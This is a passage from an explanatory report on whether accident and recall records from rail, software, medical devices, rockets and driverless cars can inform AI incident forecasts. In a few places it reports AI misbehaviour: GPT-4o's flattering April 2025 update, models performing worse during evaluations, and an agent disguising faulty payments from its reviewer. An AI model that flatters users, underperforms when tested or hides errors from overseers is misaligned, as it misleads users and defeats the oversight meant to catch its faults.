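Ladkin and Littlewood think the mix of inputs must be identical, not just similar. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's operating record will usually leave this mode out, so a new user whose equipment occasionally produces that combination will see failures they could not have predicted from the record.

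Suppose the record contains 10 million hours without a failure, which puts an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the hourly failure rate. If the new equipment produces the fatal combination once in 10,000 hours, the true rate is more than 300 times the bound. (These figures are invented.)

Conditions that nobody thought to record can have the same effect. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

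Ladkin and Littlewood's requirement would rule out most transfers, because no two uses produce exactly the same inputs. They say they cannot see how anyone could meet it for an operating system. The requirement makes sense for proving a very low failure rate, but it is too strict for a forecaster who only needs a reasonable starting estimate. Still, their examples show that one small difference in use can matter more than millions of hours of experience.

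### Equivalent medical devices

Most medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, which the FDA calls a *predicate*. The FDA says this means the new device is "as safe and effective" as the predicate, as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals*. More than 3,000 devices a year go through this procedure, according to RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory professionals.

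Under US law, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or different ones that do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate must be legally marketed, but the manufacturer doesn't have to show that the predicate has a good safety record.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 uses equivalence for a narrower purpose, which is to decide whether a manufacturer can rely on clinical data from another device. The two devices must be equivalent in three ways:

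- **Technical:** they have a similar design, specifications and principles of operation, and doctors use them under similar conditions.
- **Biological:** the same materials touch the same tissues or body fluids, for a similar length of time.
- **Clinical:** they treat the same condition at the same place in the body, in similar patients and with the same kind of user.

Any remaining differences must not be clinically significant. A hip implant with a new coating could pass the clinical test, because it treats the same patients for the same condition, but fail the biological one, because a different substance touches the bone. For implants and other high-risk devices, a manufacturer that relies on a competitor's device for the comparison also needs a contract giving it access to the competitor's technical documentation.

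### Whether equivalence predicts safety

The FDA has cleared enough devices for researchers to study what happens after clearance. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., *JAMA*, 2023) examined predicates with a Class I recall, the class the FDA reserves for defects likely to cause serious harm or death.

Kadakia and colleagues studied all 156 devices with 510(k) clearance that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Manufacturers had used 104 of the 156 devices as predicates for 265 newer devices, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. The risk of a Class I recall was 6.4 times as high for devices whose predicates had Class I recalls as for matched controls (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

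The 44% figure applies only to 510(k) devices that had a Class I recall themselves, although Becker's Hospital Review reported it as the share of all 510(k) devices with recalled predicates. The comparison with matched controls is better evidence because it shows how much the risk differed.

A ratio of 6.4 can still mean a low absolute risk. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found Class I recalls for 11 of 3,194 cleared devices, or 0.3%. Even 6.4 times that risk would be about 2%. Other kinds of device may well have higher rates.

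A second study in the same issue of *JAMA*, by Everhart and colleagues, covered 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. RAPS reports that about 11% later had a Class I or Class II recall. According to MedTech Dive, devices whose predicates had at least three ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled. An 81% increase on the overall rate would be a risk of about one in five. Devices with older predicates had fewer recalls, perhaps because a long time on the market exposes faults or because older designs tend to be simpler.

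These results suggest that equivalence has some meaning, since recalls of a predicate help predict recalls of its descendants. But the studies cannot show that inherited faults caused the later recalls. A manufacturer with poor quality control might keep producing faulty devices, and some kinds of device may be hard to make safely. The FDA disputed the criticism, telling The Hill that it acts to keep a new device off the market if the device still has the predicate's fault.

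Recall records don't show whether comparison works better or worse than clinical trials. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that 97% of recalled devices had come through 510(k), the comparison route. Because so many devices take that route, the figure doesn't show that they are recalled more often. The FDA requires a stricter review, usually with clinical trials, for the riskiest devices. These were 2.7 times as likely as 510(k) devices to have a recall at any given time, and 7.3 times as likely to have a high-risk one. They are more dangerous to begin with, so their higher recall rate doesn't show that comparison is the better method.

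Trials have also been a poor guide to which high-risk devices will fail. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that over a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved in the last decade had serious recalls, and that no device characteristic consistently predicted them.

Comparisons can also form long chains. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes that each have more than 100 descendants, and looks for the evidence behind them. Two were on the market before the FDA had to review devices, and the summaries for six others were missing from the FDA's database. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results, and none of them presented clinical data.

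A series of changes can add up to a large one even when each looks reasonable. If, hypothetically, every new surgical mesh were 5% stiffer than its predicate (the earlier device it is compared with), the tenth generation would be 63% stiffer than the original. A forecaster should therefore compare a new system directly with the one that has the safety record, not with an intermediate version already judged similar.

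### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded less than a minute into its first flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) attributes the loss to software reused from Ariane 4, where it had not failed in this way.

The software ran in two identical units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One routine aligned the units before lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without a wait of 45 minutes or more. Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the developers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change working software.

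The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might exceed such a limit. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to save processing capacity, reasoning that these could not get too large. The horizontal variable did stay within the limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number overflowed.

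The backup unit shut down first, and the active one followed within a tenth of a second. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply, and air pressure tore it apart.

Ariane 5 would have failed the EU rail test's criterion of similar operational conditions. It would have done well on some of the other criteria, because the software was almost unchanged and engineers had tested the units against environmental stresses greater than those they expected on Ariane 5. More successful Ariane 4 flights would have provided no evidence about this fault, because the variable could not reach its limit on that rocket's flight path.

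The Board found that feeding the planned Ariane 5 flight path into a real unit on the ground would have exposed the problem. But the companies and agencies involved had agreed to leave that flight path out of the unit's specification. They also used a simulated unit in their full-flight tests, partly because they considered the real one already qualified. The Board warned of "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated such equipment.

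### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, killing some patients and seriously injuring others. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstruct the accidents from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

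AECL and a French company had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, by adding a computer to existing designs. The computer made them more convenient, but the machines could work without it and kept their hardware *interlocks*, which block the beam when the settings are dangerous. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and left out some of the interlocks, relying on software instead.

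A single programmer developed the Therac-25's software from the Therac-6 code. It also included routines from the Therac-20, though AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know this. After the accidents, investigators found related faults in the Therac-20's software. These faults had injured nobody because the Therac-20's interlocks prevented overdoses.

This transfer did not meet the criterion of similar functions and interfaces. In the Therac-20, independent hardware interlocks protected the patient from software errors. In the Therac-25, the software also had to prevent overdoses, and its record on the older machines provided no evidence that it could. The transfer also did not meet the IEC's condition that somebody must detect and report failures, because the interlocks had hidden the software's faults.

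Suppose, for illustration, that the software selects a dangerous setting once in 10,000 treatments, and the interlock fails to block one in 1,000 of those. Patients then receive an overdose once in 10 million treatments. Without the interlock, the same software causes an overdose once in 10,000 treatments, or 1,000 times as often. The older machine's injury record reflects the software and interlock together, so nobody can use it to estimate the safety of the software alone. A log of how often the interlock blocked a dangerous setting would have been far more useful, much like the near misses in a nuclear precursor analysis.

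AECL left programming errors out of its March 1983 safety analysis, assuming that extensive testing, including use in the field, had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and did not explain how it got that figure. AECL later told two hospitals that an overdose was impossible.

Leveson and Turner warn against looking for a single cause of the Therac-25 accidents. Besides the missing interlocks, they describe poor documentation and very little testing of the software on its own. In 1987, AECL announced a hardware circuit that would shut off the beam after one pulse if the radiation was too high, whatever the software did. Such protection is not always independent today, because software often controls the hardware backups that remain, as Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective thirty years after the accidents.

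### The criteria that sectors share

Rail, electronics and medical regulators use different terms, but their tests ask for many of the same things.

| Criterion | EU rail | IEC 61508 | US devices | EU devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old system has a suitable record | Acceptably safe in use and still approvable | Enough hours without failure | Legally marketed, even if recalled | Clinical data available |
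| Functions match | Similar functions and interfaces | Only functions and interfaces with a record | Same intended use | Same clinical purpose |
| Design matches | Similar system | Identical software version | Same technology, or no different safety questions | Similar design, same materials |
| Conditions of use match | Similar operation and environment | Similar mix of inputs | Partly, through intended use | Similar patients, same kind of user |
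| Somebody analyses the differences | Must show equal safety | Impact analysis | Must show equal safety | No clinically significant difference |

Engineers would have caught both failed transfers if they had applied the table's criteria to the right hazard. The Therac-25 also suggests requiring that the old system's failures were visible, a criterion that only the IEC makes explicit. The rail regulation adds other warning signs. A company deciding whether a change is significant must consider how new and complex the change is, how bad a failure could be, and whether the company can monitor and reverse the change.

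Regulators wrote these rules to decide whether to accept a design, not to measure how much one accident record tells us about another. None of the rules includes a numerical measure of similarity, and failing a criterion usually means that the company must provide more evidence, not that its system is dangerous. A forecaster who uses the criteria to set a similarity weight is therefore applying them to a new purpose and has to choose the numbers by judgement.

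A low weight also cannot correct for every difference, because it weakens the evidence without changing the rate. Suppose the older radiotherapy machine in the invented example had given 3 million treatments without an overdose. The rule of three puts an upper bound of one in a million on its overdose rate. With a similarity weight of 0.1, the record counts as 300,000 treatments and the bound rises to one in 100,000. But the new machine, without the interlock, gives an overdose once in 10,000 treatments, ten times the weaker bound. A forecaster who knows that a safeguard is missing would do better to estimate how often it prevented harm and raise the rate accordingly. The weight can then express doubt about differences whose effects nobody knows how to estimate.

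## Which differences between AI and older technologies limit a transfer

When a forecaster uses an older technology's record for AI, the rate or severity distribution may be wrong, the incidents may not be independent, or the trend may not continue. The forecaster can correct some of these errors by finding out which conditions differ and how common each is in the new use.

### When a result carries over

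Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out when researchers can apply a result from one population to another, which they call *transportability*. Suppose researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, they can estimate its effect in New York by averaging the effects on each age group in Los Angeles, weighted by that group's share of New York's population.

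The same calculation works for accident rates. The forecaster multiplies the old rate under each operating condition by that condition's share of the new use, then adds the results. The figures below are for an invented bus company expanding from one town to another.

| | Dry roads | Wet roads | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million km | 2 | 10 | |
| Share of driving in the old town | 90% | 10% | 2.8 incidents per million km |
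| Share of driving in the new town | 60% | 40% | 5.2 incidents per million km |

A forecaster who used the old town's overall rate would expect about half as many incidents as the new town will have. The correction is valid only if the incident rate on dry roads is the same in both towns, and likewise for wet roads. If the new buses are driverless and their cameras handle reflections poorly, they might have 30 incidents per million kilometres on wet roads. The overall rate would then be 13.2 per million kilometres, and a forecaster could not have predicted this by reweighting the old record.

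Reweighting can even introduce an error. Suppose the company never recorded the weather, only whether the wipers were on. If the new buses have wipers that start at the first drop, the share of driving with wipers on will rise even if it rains no more often, and reweighting will wrongly raise the forecast. The company can't tell from the wiper data alone whether the wipers or the weather changed. Pearl and Bareinboim give a similar example, in which language skills stand in for age, and conclude that transportability depends on causes, not just on statistics.

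### Copies that fail together

Two copies of an AI program can make the same mistake at the same moment, whereas two bus drivers who misjudge the same bend usually do so on different days. When copies fail together, the incidents are not independent. Severity also changes, because one fault can harm everyone who uses the system.

Ordinary software has already failed on many machines at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file was live for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that it crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

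CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file's format had 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's test files and several earlier releases worked because they accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never needed to read it. The new file required a specific match in that field, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

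On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in Wuhan, China, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries (Los Angeles Times, *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, 2026). Baidu had only hundreds of taxis in the city, so a large share of the fleet failed in one evening. The failure also affected future exposure, because China then stopped issuing new permits for such vehicles (The Straits Times, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*). It had resumed by late July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026).

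A short record can easily miss a shared fault that stops a whole fleet, just as it can miss the ferry line's rare disaster. If such a fault occurred once every 25 years on average, there would be a 92% chance that a two-year record contained none.

Forecasters can estimate one rate for failures of single copies of an AI system and another for faults that affect all copies. The second rate should be per update, or per year of running a shared service, and records of software outages are a better source for it than transport accidents. The number of copies that fail depends on how the developer releases changes. In July 2024, a faulty file from CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. The company now sends each new file to a small group of computers first and checks the results before releasing it more widely. If it had done so then, and the first group had contained 1% of the computers that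 crashed, the file might have crashed only 85,000. Staged releases are less useful against faults that appear slowly, and they don't help when a shared server breaks down.

Identical copies also have an advantage, because a developer can repair all of them at once. In aviation, by contrast, United had no established way in 1974 to pass on to TWA's pilots its warning about the approach to Dulles. For faults that developers notice and understand, repeat accidents should therefore become rare more quickly than they did in aviation.

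### Deliberate misuse

Accident records mostly leave out deliberate harm. The EU's rail statistics, for example, exclude suicides. But malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* and 57% of those from 2025. These percentages are based on the number of reported incidents, not the amount of harm. Deepfake scams were still prominent in a spring 2026 roundup by the AI Incident Database (2026), alongside a growing group of incidents involving AI agents.

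An accident rate borrowed from an older technology leaves out malicious incidents, which a forecast of all AI incidents has to include. If 57% of AI incidents are malicious, even a perfect forecast of the rest would cover only 43% of the total. A forecaster could multiply that forecast by 2.3 to make up the difference, but the multiplier would soon be out of date, because MIT finds that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

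Misuse also doesn't depend on a malfunction. A voice-cloning program that works reliably is more useful to a scammer than one that often fails, so better engineering could reduce accidents but increase fraud. It makes more sense to forecast misuse separately, using records of fraud and cybercrime, with exposure measured in something like the number of people a scammer can reach. This is only a partial solution because criminals, unlike mechanical faults, adapt to safeguards. When one bank blocks a type of scam, scammers can try its competitors.

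### Frequent updates

OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in about a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made the model flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated tests gave good results, and a small trial group liked the new version. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

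Because developers update AI systems often, an incident rate measured on one version may be wrong for the next, and a trend line through five versions describes five somewhat different products. If a system gets five updates a year, each version lasts about ten weeks, so a harm that takes a year to develop, such as emotional dependence, is hard to attribute to any one version. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to specify the people, tasks, setting and AI system to which their findings apply, partly because AI systems change rapidly. Forecasters should likewise state which version each rate applies to.

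Forecasters could instead use the number of updates as the measure of exposure and count how many go wrong. If the April update was one of OpenAI's five, the company withdrew one update in five. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would then run from below 1% to about 72%. Partial pooling with other companies' updates would narrow this range if those companies test and release their software in similar ways.

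Pre-release tests can't fully replace a record of how an AI system performs in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, which implies that some harms appear only after deployment.

### Uses with no natural unit of exposure

Airlines can count flights, but one "use" of a chatbot could be a message, a conversation or a month of daily advice. The choice of unit can determine whether the incident rate rises or falls. Suppose a million people each send 10 messages in one year and 40 in the next, and the number of harmful incidents rises from 100 to 200. The rate per message halves, while the rate per user doubles.

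Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that exposure is part of an evaluator's question, not a correction to add afterwards. They recommend that anyone comparing deployed AI systems first specify the outcome, the opportunities for it to occur, the conditions of use and the comparison group. Two people who reported opposite trends for the chatbot would then at least be able to see why their results differed.

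Reweighting also requires knowing the share of each kind of use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that past conversations alone cannot determine what people will ask a language model next, because this also depends on the model's answers, the interface and the work people are doing. For example, OpenAI said that by May 2025 it was seeing more use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. New uses can change the severity distribution of incidents as well as their rate, since bad advice about a recipe usually does less harm than bad advice about suicidal thoughts.

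Differences in use are easier to adjust for when an AI system has a single, well-defined purpose. A hospital with a medication chatbot could count consultations, separate simple questions from those about dangerous drug combinations, and reweight the record of a nurses' advice line to match. It should measure the share of each type after the chatbot is in use, because patients might ask a chatbot questions they would never ask a nurse. For a general-purpose assistant, no adjustment can account for uses that nobody has thought of yet.

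### Missing safeguards

The accident rate of an established industry reflects its safeguards as well as its technology. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* is an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which publishes research on the dangers of advanced AI. The essay describes how mature industries add several layers of protection to operations that could kill many people, and do not begin an operation if they cannot guarantee its safety to the required level. A forecaster who applies a refinery's accident rate to an AI company without such protections will underestimate the risk.

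Missing safeguards can increase both the rate and the severity of accidents. Without an alarm, more faults turn into accidents, and without an emergency shut-off, each accident does more harm. If engineers know how often a safeguard worked, they can raise the forecast accident rate to allow for its absence, as in the example of the missing radiotherapy interlock.

A safeguard's performance on ordinary days can be misleading. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks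 during its early deployment. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that its fleet had since grown to more than 2,500 vehicles across several cities.

A forecaster who had measured how quickly remote workers responded to driverless cars on a normal day would have overestimated how much they could help in a blackout, when many cars needed them for the same reason. A drill in which hundreds of cars need help at once would give a better estimate. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

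### Matching past incidents to new products

Forecasters can also look for individual past incidents that resemble a new product, without calculating a rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents, collected for this purpose. Harm occurred in 81 (24%) of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. Kumar, HN and colleagues warn that this share does not measure the risk of using agents, because the registry includes many demonstrations by researchers.

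*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) automated the search for similar cases by matching 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC with 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new products. GPT-4o described each incident and product using eight features, and the researchers later added 13 more.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Technical | Technology type, model class |
| Operational | Application domain, deployment setting, scale of operation |
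| User-facing | Target user group, interaction modality (such as text or voice), output type |
| Added after the user study | Harm categories, failure mechanism, vulnerable groups affected, safeguards present, mitigation feasibility, mitigation cost, regulatory regimes, country, data types, data sources, data visibility, how harm spreads, how fast it spreads |

RiskLens scores how relevant an incident is to a product by adding points for each feature they share and for similar wording, then converting the total to a number between 0 and 1. Tang and colleagues set the points for each feature using GPT-4o's relevance ratings of 50,000 product-incident pairs.

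They then tested RiskLens against a simpler program that looks only at wording. GPT-4o compared the two programs' suggestions for each of 50 new products, without being told which program had made them. It chose RiskLens's suggestion in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For a digital wallet, for instance, RiskLens suggested a case in which users of the chatbot service Character.AI could see other people's private conversations, while the simpler program suggested a dispute over the images Adobe had used to train an image generator.

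Twenty-one people with AI experience tried RiskLens and described what it overlooked. One pointed out that rules on personal data differ between Europe and the United States, so an incident in one place might not be relevant in the other. After Tang and colleagues added 13 features, RiskLens won 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4%). This win rate is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because GPT-4o judged the second set using new criteria that covered some of the same things as the new features.

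A language model supplied both the relevance labels and the pairwise judgements, which favours a system that learned to imitate its ratings. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. This is some evidence that GPT-4o's choices were sensible, but the study tests perceived relevance, not whether matched incidents predict later failures. The system had a win rate of 85.3% in a further test on products from the following 20 months, but this also relied on GPT-4o's preferences. The studies of FDA recalls are more informative here because they checked what happened to the devices later.

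Using the RiskLens score as a similarity weight would be a mistake, even though both run from 0 to 1, because the expanded version counts a match in deployment setting about four times as much as a match in safeguards. Under that weighting, the Therac-20 would probably have been a close match for the Therac-25, even though the Therac-25 lacked the earlier machine's hardware interlocks. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that recording whether a safeguard exists does not show whether it would stop a particular failure. RiskLens seems more useful for finding possible failures that a product team has not considered.

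### Whether advanced AI is too different

The MIRI essay argues that older sectors offer little help in estimating the risk from AI that is smarter than people. Refinery engineers usually have years of data and detailed causal models, but there are no past cases of superintelligent machines to study. The essay concludes that traditional risk assessment methods "mostly fail" for such AI. It estimates the chance of human extinction using the median answer of 5% to 10% from a 2023 survey of AI experts.

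The argument is stronger if AI systems can conceal their failures. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. The essay warns that training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive more skilfully, which turns evident failures into hidden ones. Inspecting a corroded pipe does not change its condition, but the *International AI Safety Report* cites experiments in which models performed worse during evaluations than elsewhere. An AI system's record of near misses could therefore improve while the system became more dangerous. Pearl and Bareinboim's framework supports the same conclusion in the extreme case where two populations share no causal mechanism, because a result from one then provides no information about the other.

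The main reply is that AI systems share some causes of accidents with older technology, because people still build and supervise them. One is automation complacency, in which people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. In 1995 the officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation display for more than a day after its GPS aerial came loose, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket. In 2018 the person supervising an Uber test car repeatedly looked at a phone before the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board cited excessive reliance on automation in both cases.

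Poor handovers and untested changes recur too. Waymo's cars passed decisions to people who could not respond fast enough. Ariane 5 and CrowdStrike's file each failed under a condition nobody had tested, and OpenAI had no test for the fault in its April update. These cases show that the mechanisms recur but not how often, so they do not justify applying an older technology's overall accident rate to AI.

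Forecasters can still borrow part of an AI forecast from older technologies. Suppose a person must approve every payment that an AI agent proposes. The rate of bad proposals has to come from tests of the agent, but the chance that a bored reviewer approves one could come from studies of other people who monitor reliable machines. This seems reasonable for systems that make unintentional errors, but much less so for an AI system that can mislead its supervisors. A reviewer who misses one faulty payment in 20 might miss nearly every one that the agent had deliberately disguised.

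## Driverless cars and AI medical devices compared with their sectors

Driverless taxis and AI medical devices entered sectors that already kept records of crashes and recalls, and both now have their own records. A forecaster can therefore compare the rate they would have predicted from the sector's records with the rate that followed, a comparison that is impossible for most AI systems.

### The Standing General Order

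Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

| | Systems that do all the driving, at least in some conditions | Systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises |
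|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, a vehicle towed away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist hit | The same, except towing |
| Report the following month | Other crashes with over $1,000 of damage, or less if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | Nothing |
| Miles driven | Not required | Not required |

In 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order in this form. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that the order will produce about 5,400 crash reports a year on fully automated vehicles. For crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, these reports should form a far more complete record than the news-based AI Incident Database, whose counts barely followed California's collision reports.

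Nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone, because companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against treating the reports as a representative sample. Some cars send crash data to their maker automatically, while other makers learn of a crash only if the owner tells them, so a company with better data links may report more crashes than others without having more. In April 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage figures for each location (IIHS, 2026), but NHTSA did not change the order.

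The series has a break in June 2025, when the reporting threshold rose. Until then, companies running fully automated vehicles had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. A drop in reports after that date could reflect the new threshold rather than safer driving.

Even a seemingly objective field in a crash report, such as whether a vehicle was towed, can mislead. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow truck, against 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. Automated vehicles were usually standing still when hit, so damage alone should have produced the opposite pattern. Jang attributes the difference to operators towing any car that can't resume driving by itself, even if it has hardly a dent. An analyst who used towing as a sign of severity would overestimate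 how bad these crashes were.

The order also covers only physical impacts, so it would not normally capture a driverless car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) reports that NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. Most of the stoppage of Baidu's taxis in Wuhan would also have been missing from a record of this kind.

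### Building a human benchmark

To judge a company's crash rate, an analyst needs to know how often human drivers would have crashed on the same trips. National crash rates are a poor guide, partly because they count crashes, while a company's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022 over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes per million miles. Those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, so Waymo therefore uses a rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would look almost 1.8 times as dangerous as them if it were compared with the lower rate.

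Waymo also adjusts for location. It takes human crashes from the counties where its taxis run, then gives more weight to the districts where they drive most, because dense city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. This is the same reweighting as in the example of the bus company and wet roads. Time of day is harder to match because nobody has good figures for how many miles people drive at each hour. In the study described below, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

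Both Waymo and the insurers' institute exclude motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use in the years the institute studied. Waymo also limits the data on human drivers to passenger vehicles, while the institute includes all vehicles because passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban miles anyway.

The analyst then has to compare crashes of similar severity. People report crashes to the police only when the damage is large enough, and often not even then. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. One remedy is to raise the human crash rate. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the recorded rate by 0.68. It doesn't adjust the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than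 they are.

The other remedy is to remove minor crashes from the company's record. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal reports from 2021 to 2024 on vehicles from Waymo, Cruise and other companies. They merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents, then dropped those on private land, those with the automation off and those too trivial to call a crash, which left 736. They then read the company's description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if it had involved an ordinary car. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of the 736, or 22%.

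These judgements are subjective, but they are consistent with how often the police were involved, which was in 68% of the crashes marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" as reportable, which biases the comparison against the driverless cars.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's figures now cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Teoh and colleagues cover the first 50 million miles, up to the end of 2024. The ratio in the table is Waymo's crash rate divided by that of human drivers. (For Waymo's own figures, the counts follow from its published percentages, and the intervals treat the human benchmark as exact.)

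| Outcome | Study | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | Teoh and colleagues | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Police-reportable, nobody hurt | Teoh and colleagues | 43 | 118 | 0.37 (0.27–0.49) |
| Police-reportable, non-fatal injury | Teoh and colleagues | 14 | 75 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
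| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 80 | 437 | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 3 | 58 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the places where they operate. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for the average driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, when compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features. Newer vehicles therefore explain little of the difference.

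How much safer the cars appear depends heavily on the human benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Dividing the lower figure by 0.68, to allow for unreported injuries, raises it only to 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area around San Francisco without weighting it towards the streets that Waymo's taxis use. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark, but would be only 64% below a benchmark of 1.87. Waymo's weighting seems the better choice for a taxi service that works mostly in dense districts, but the choice of weighting affects the estimate far more than the sampling error in the table does.

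Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in new cities or for other companies. They found 41 reportable crashes of Cruise's driverless cars but could not calculate a rate because Cruise published too little mileage data. They also note that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it may still be less safe than a sober, attentive person.

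### Minor and serious crashes

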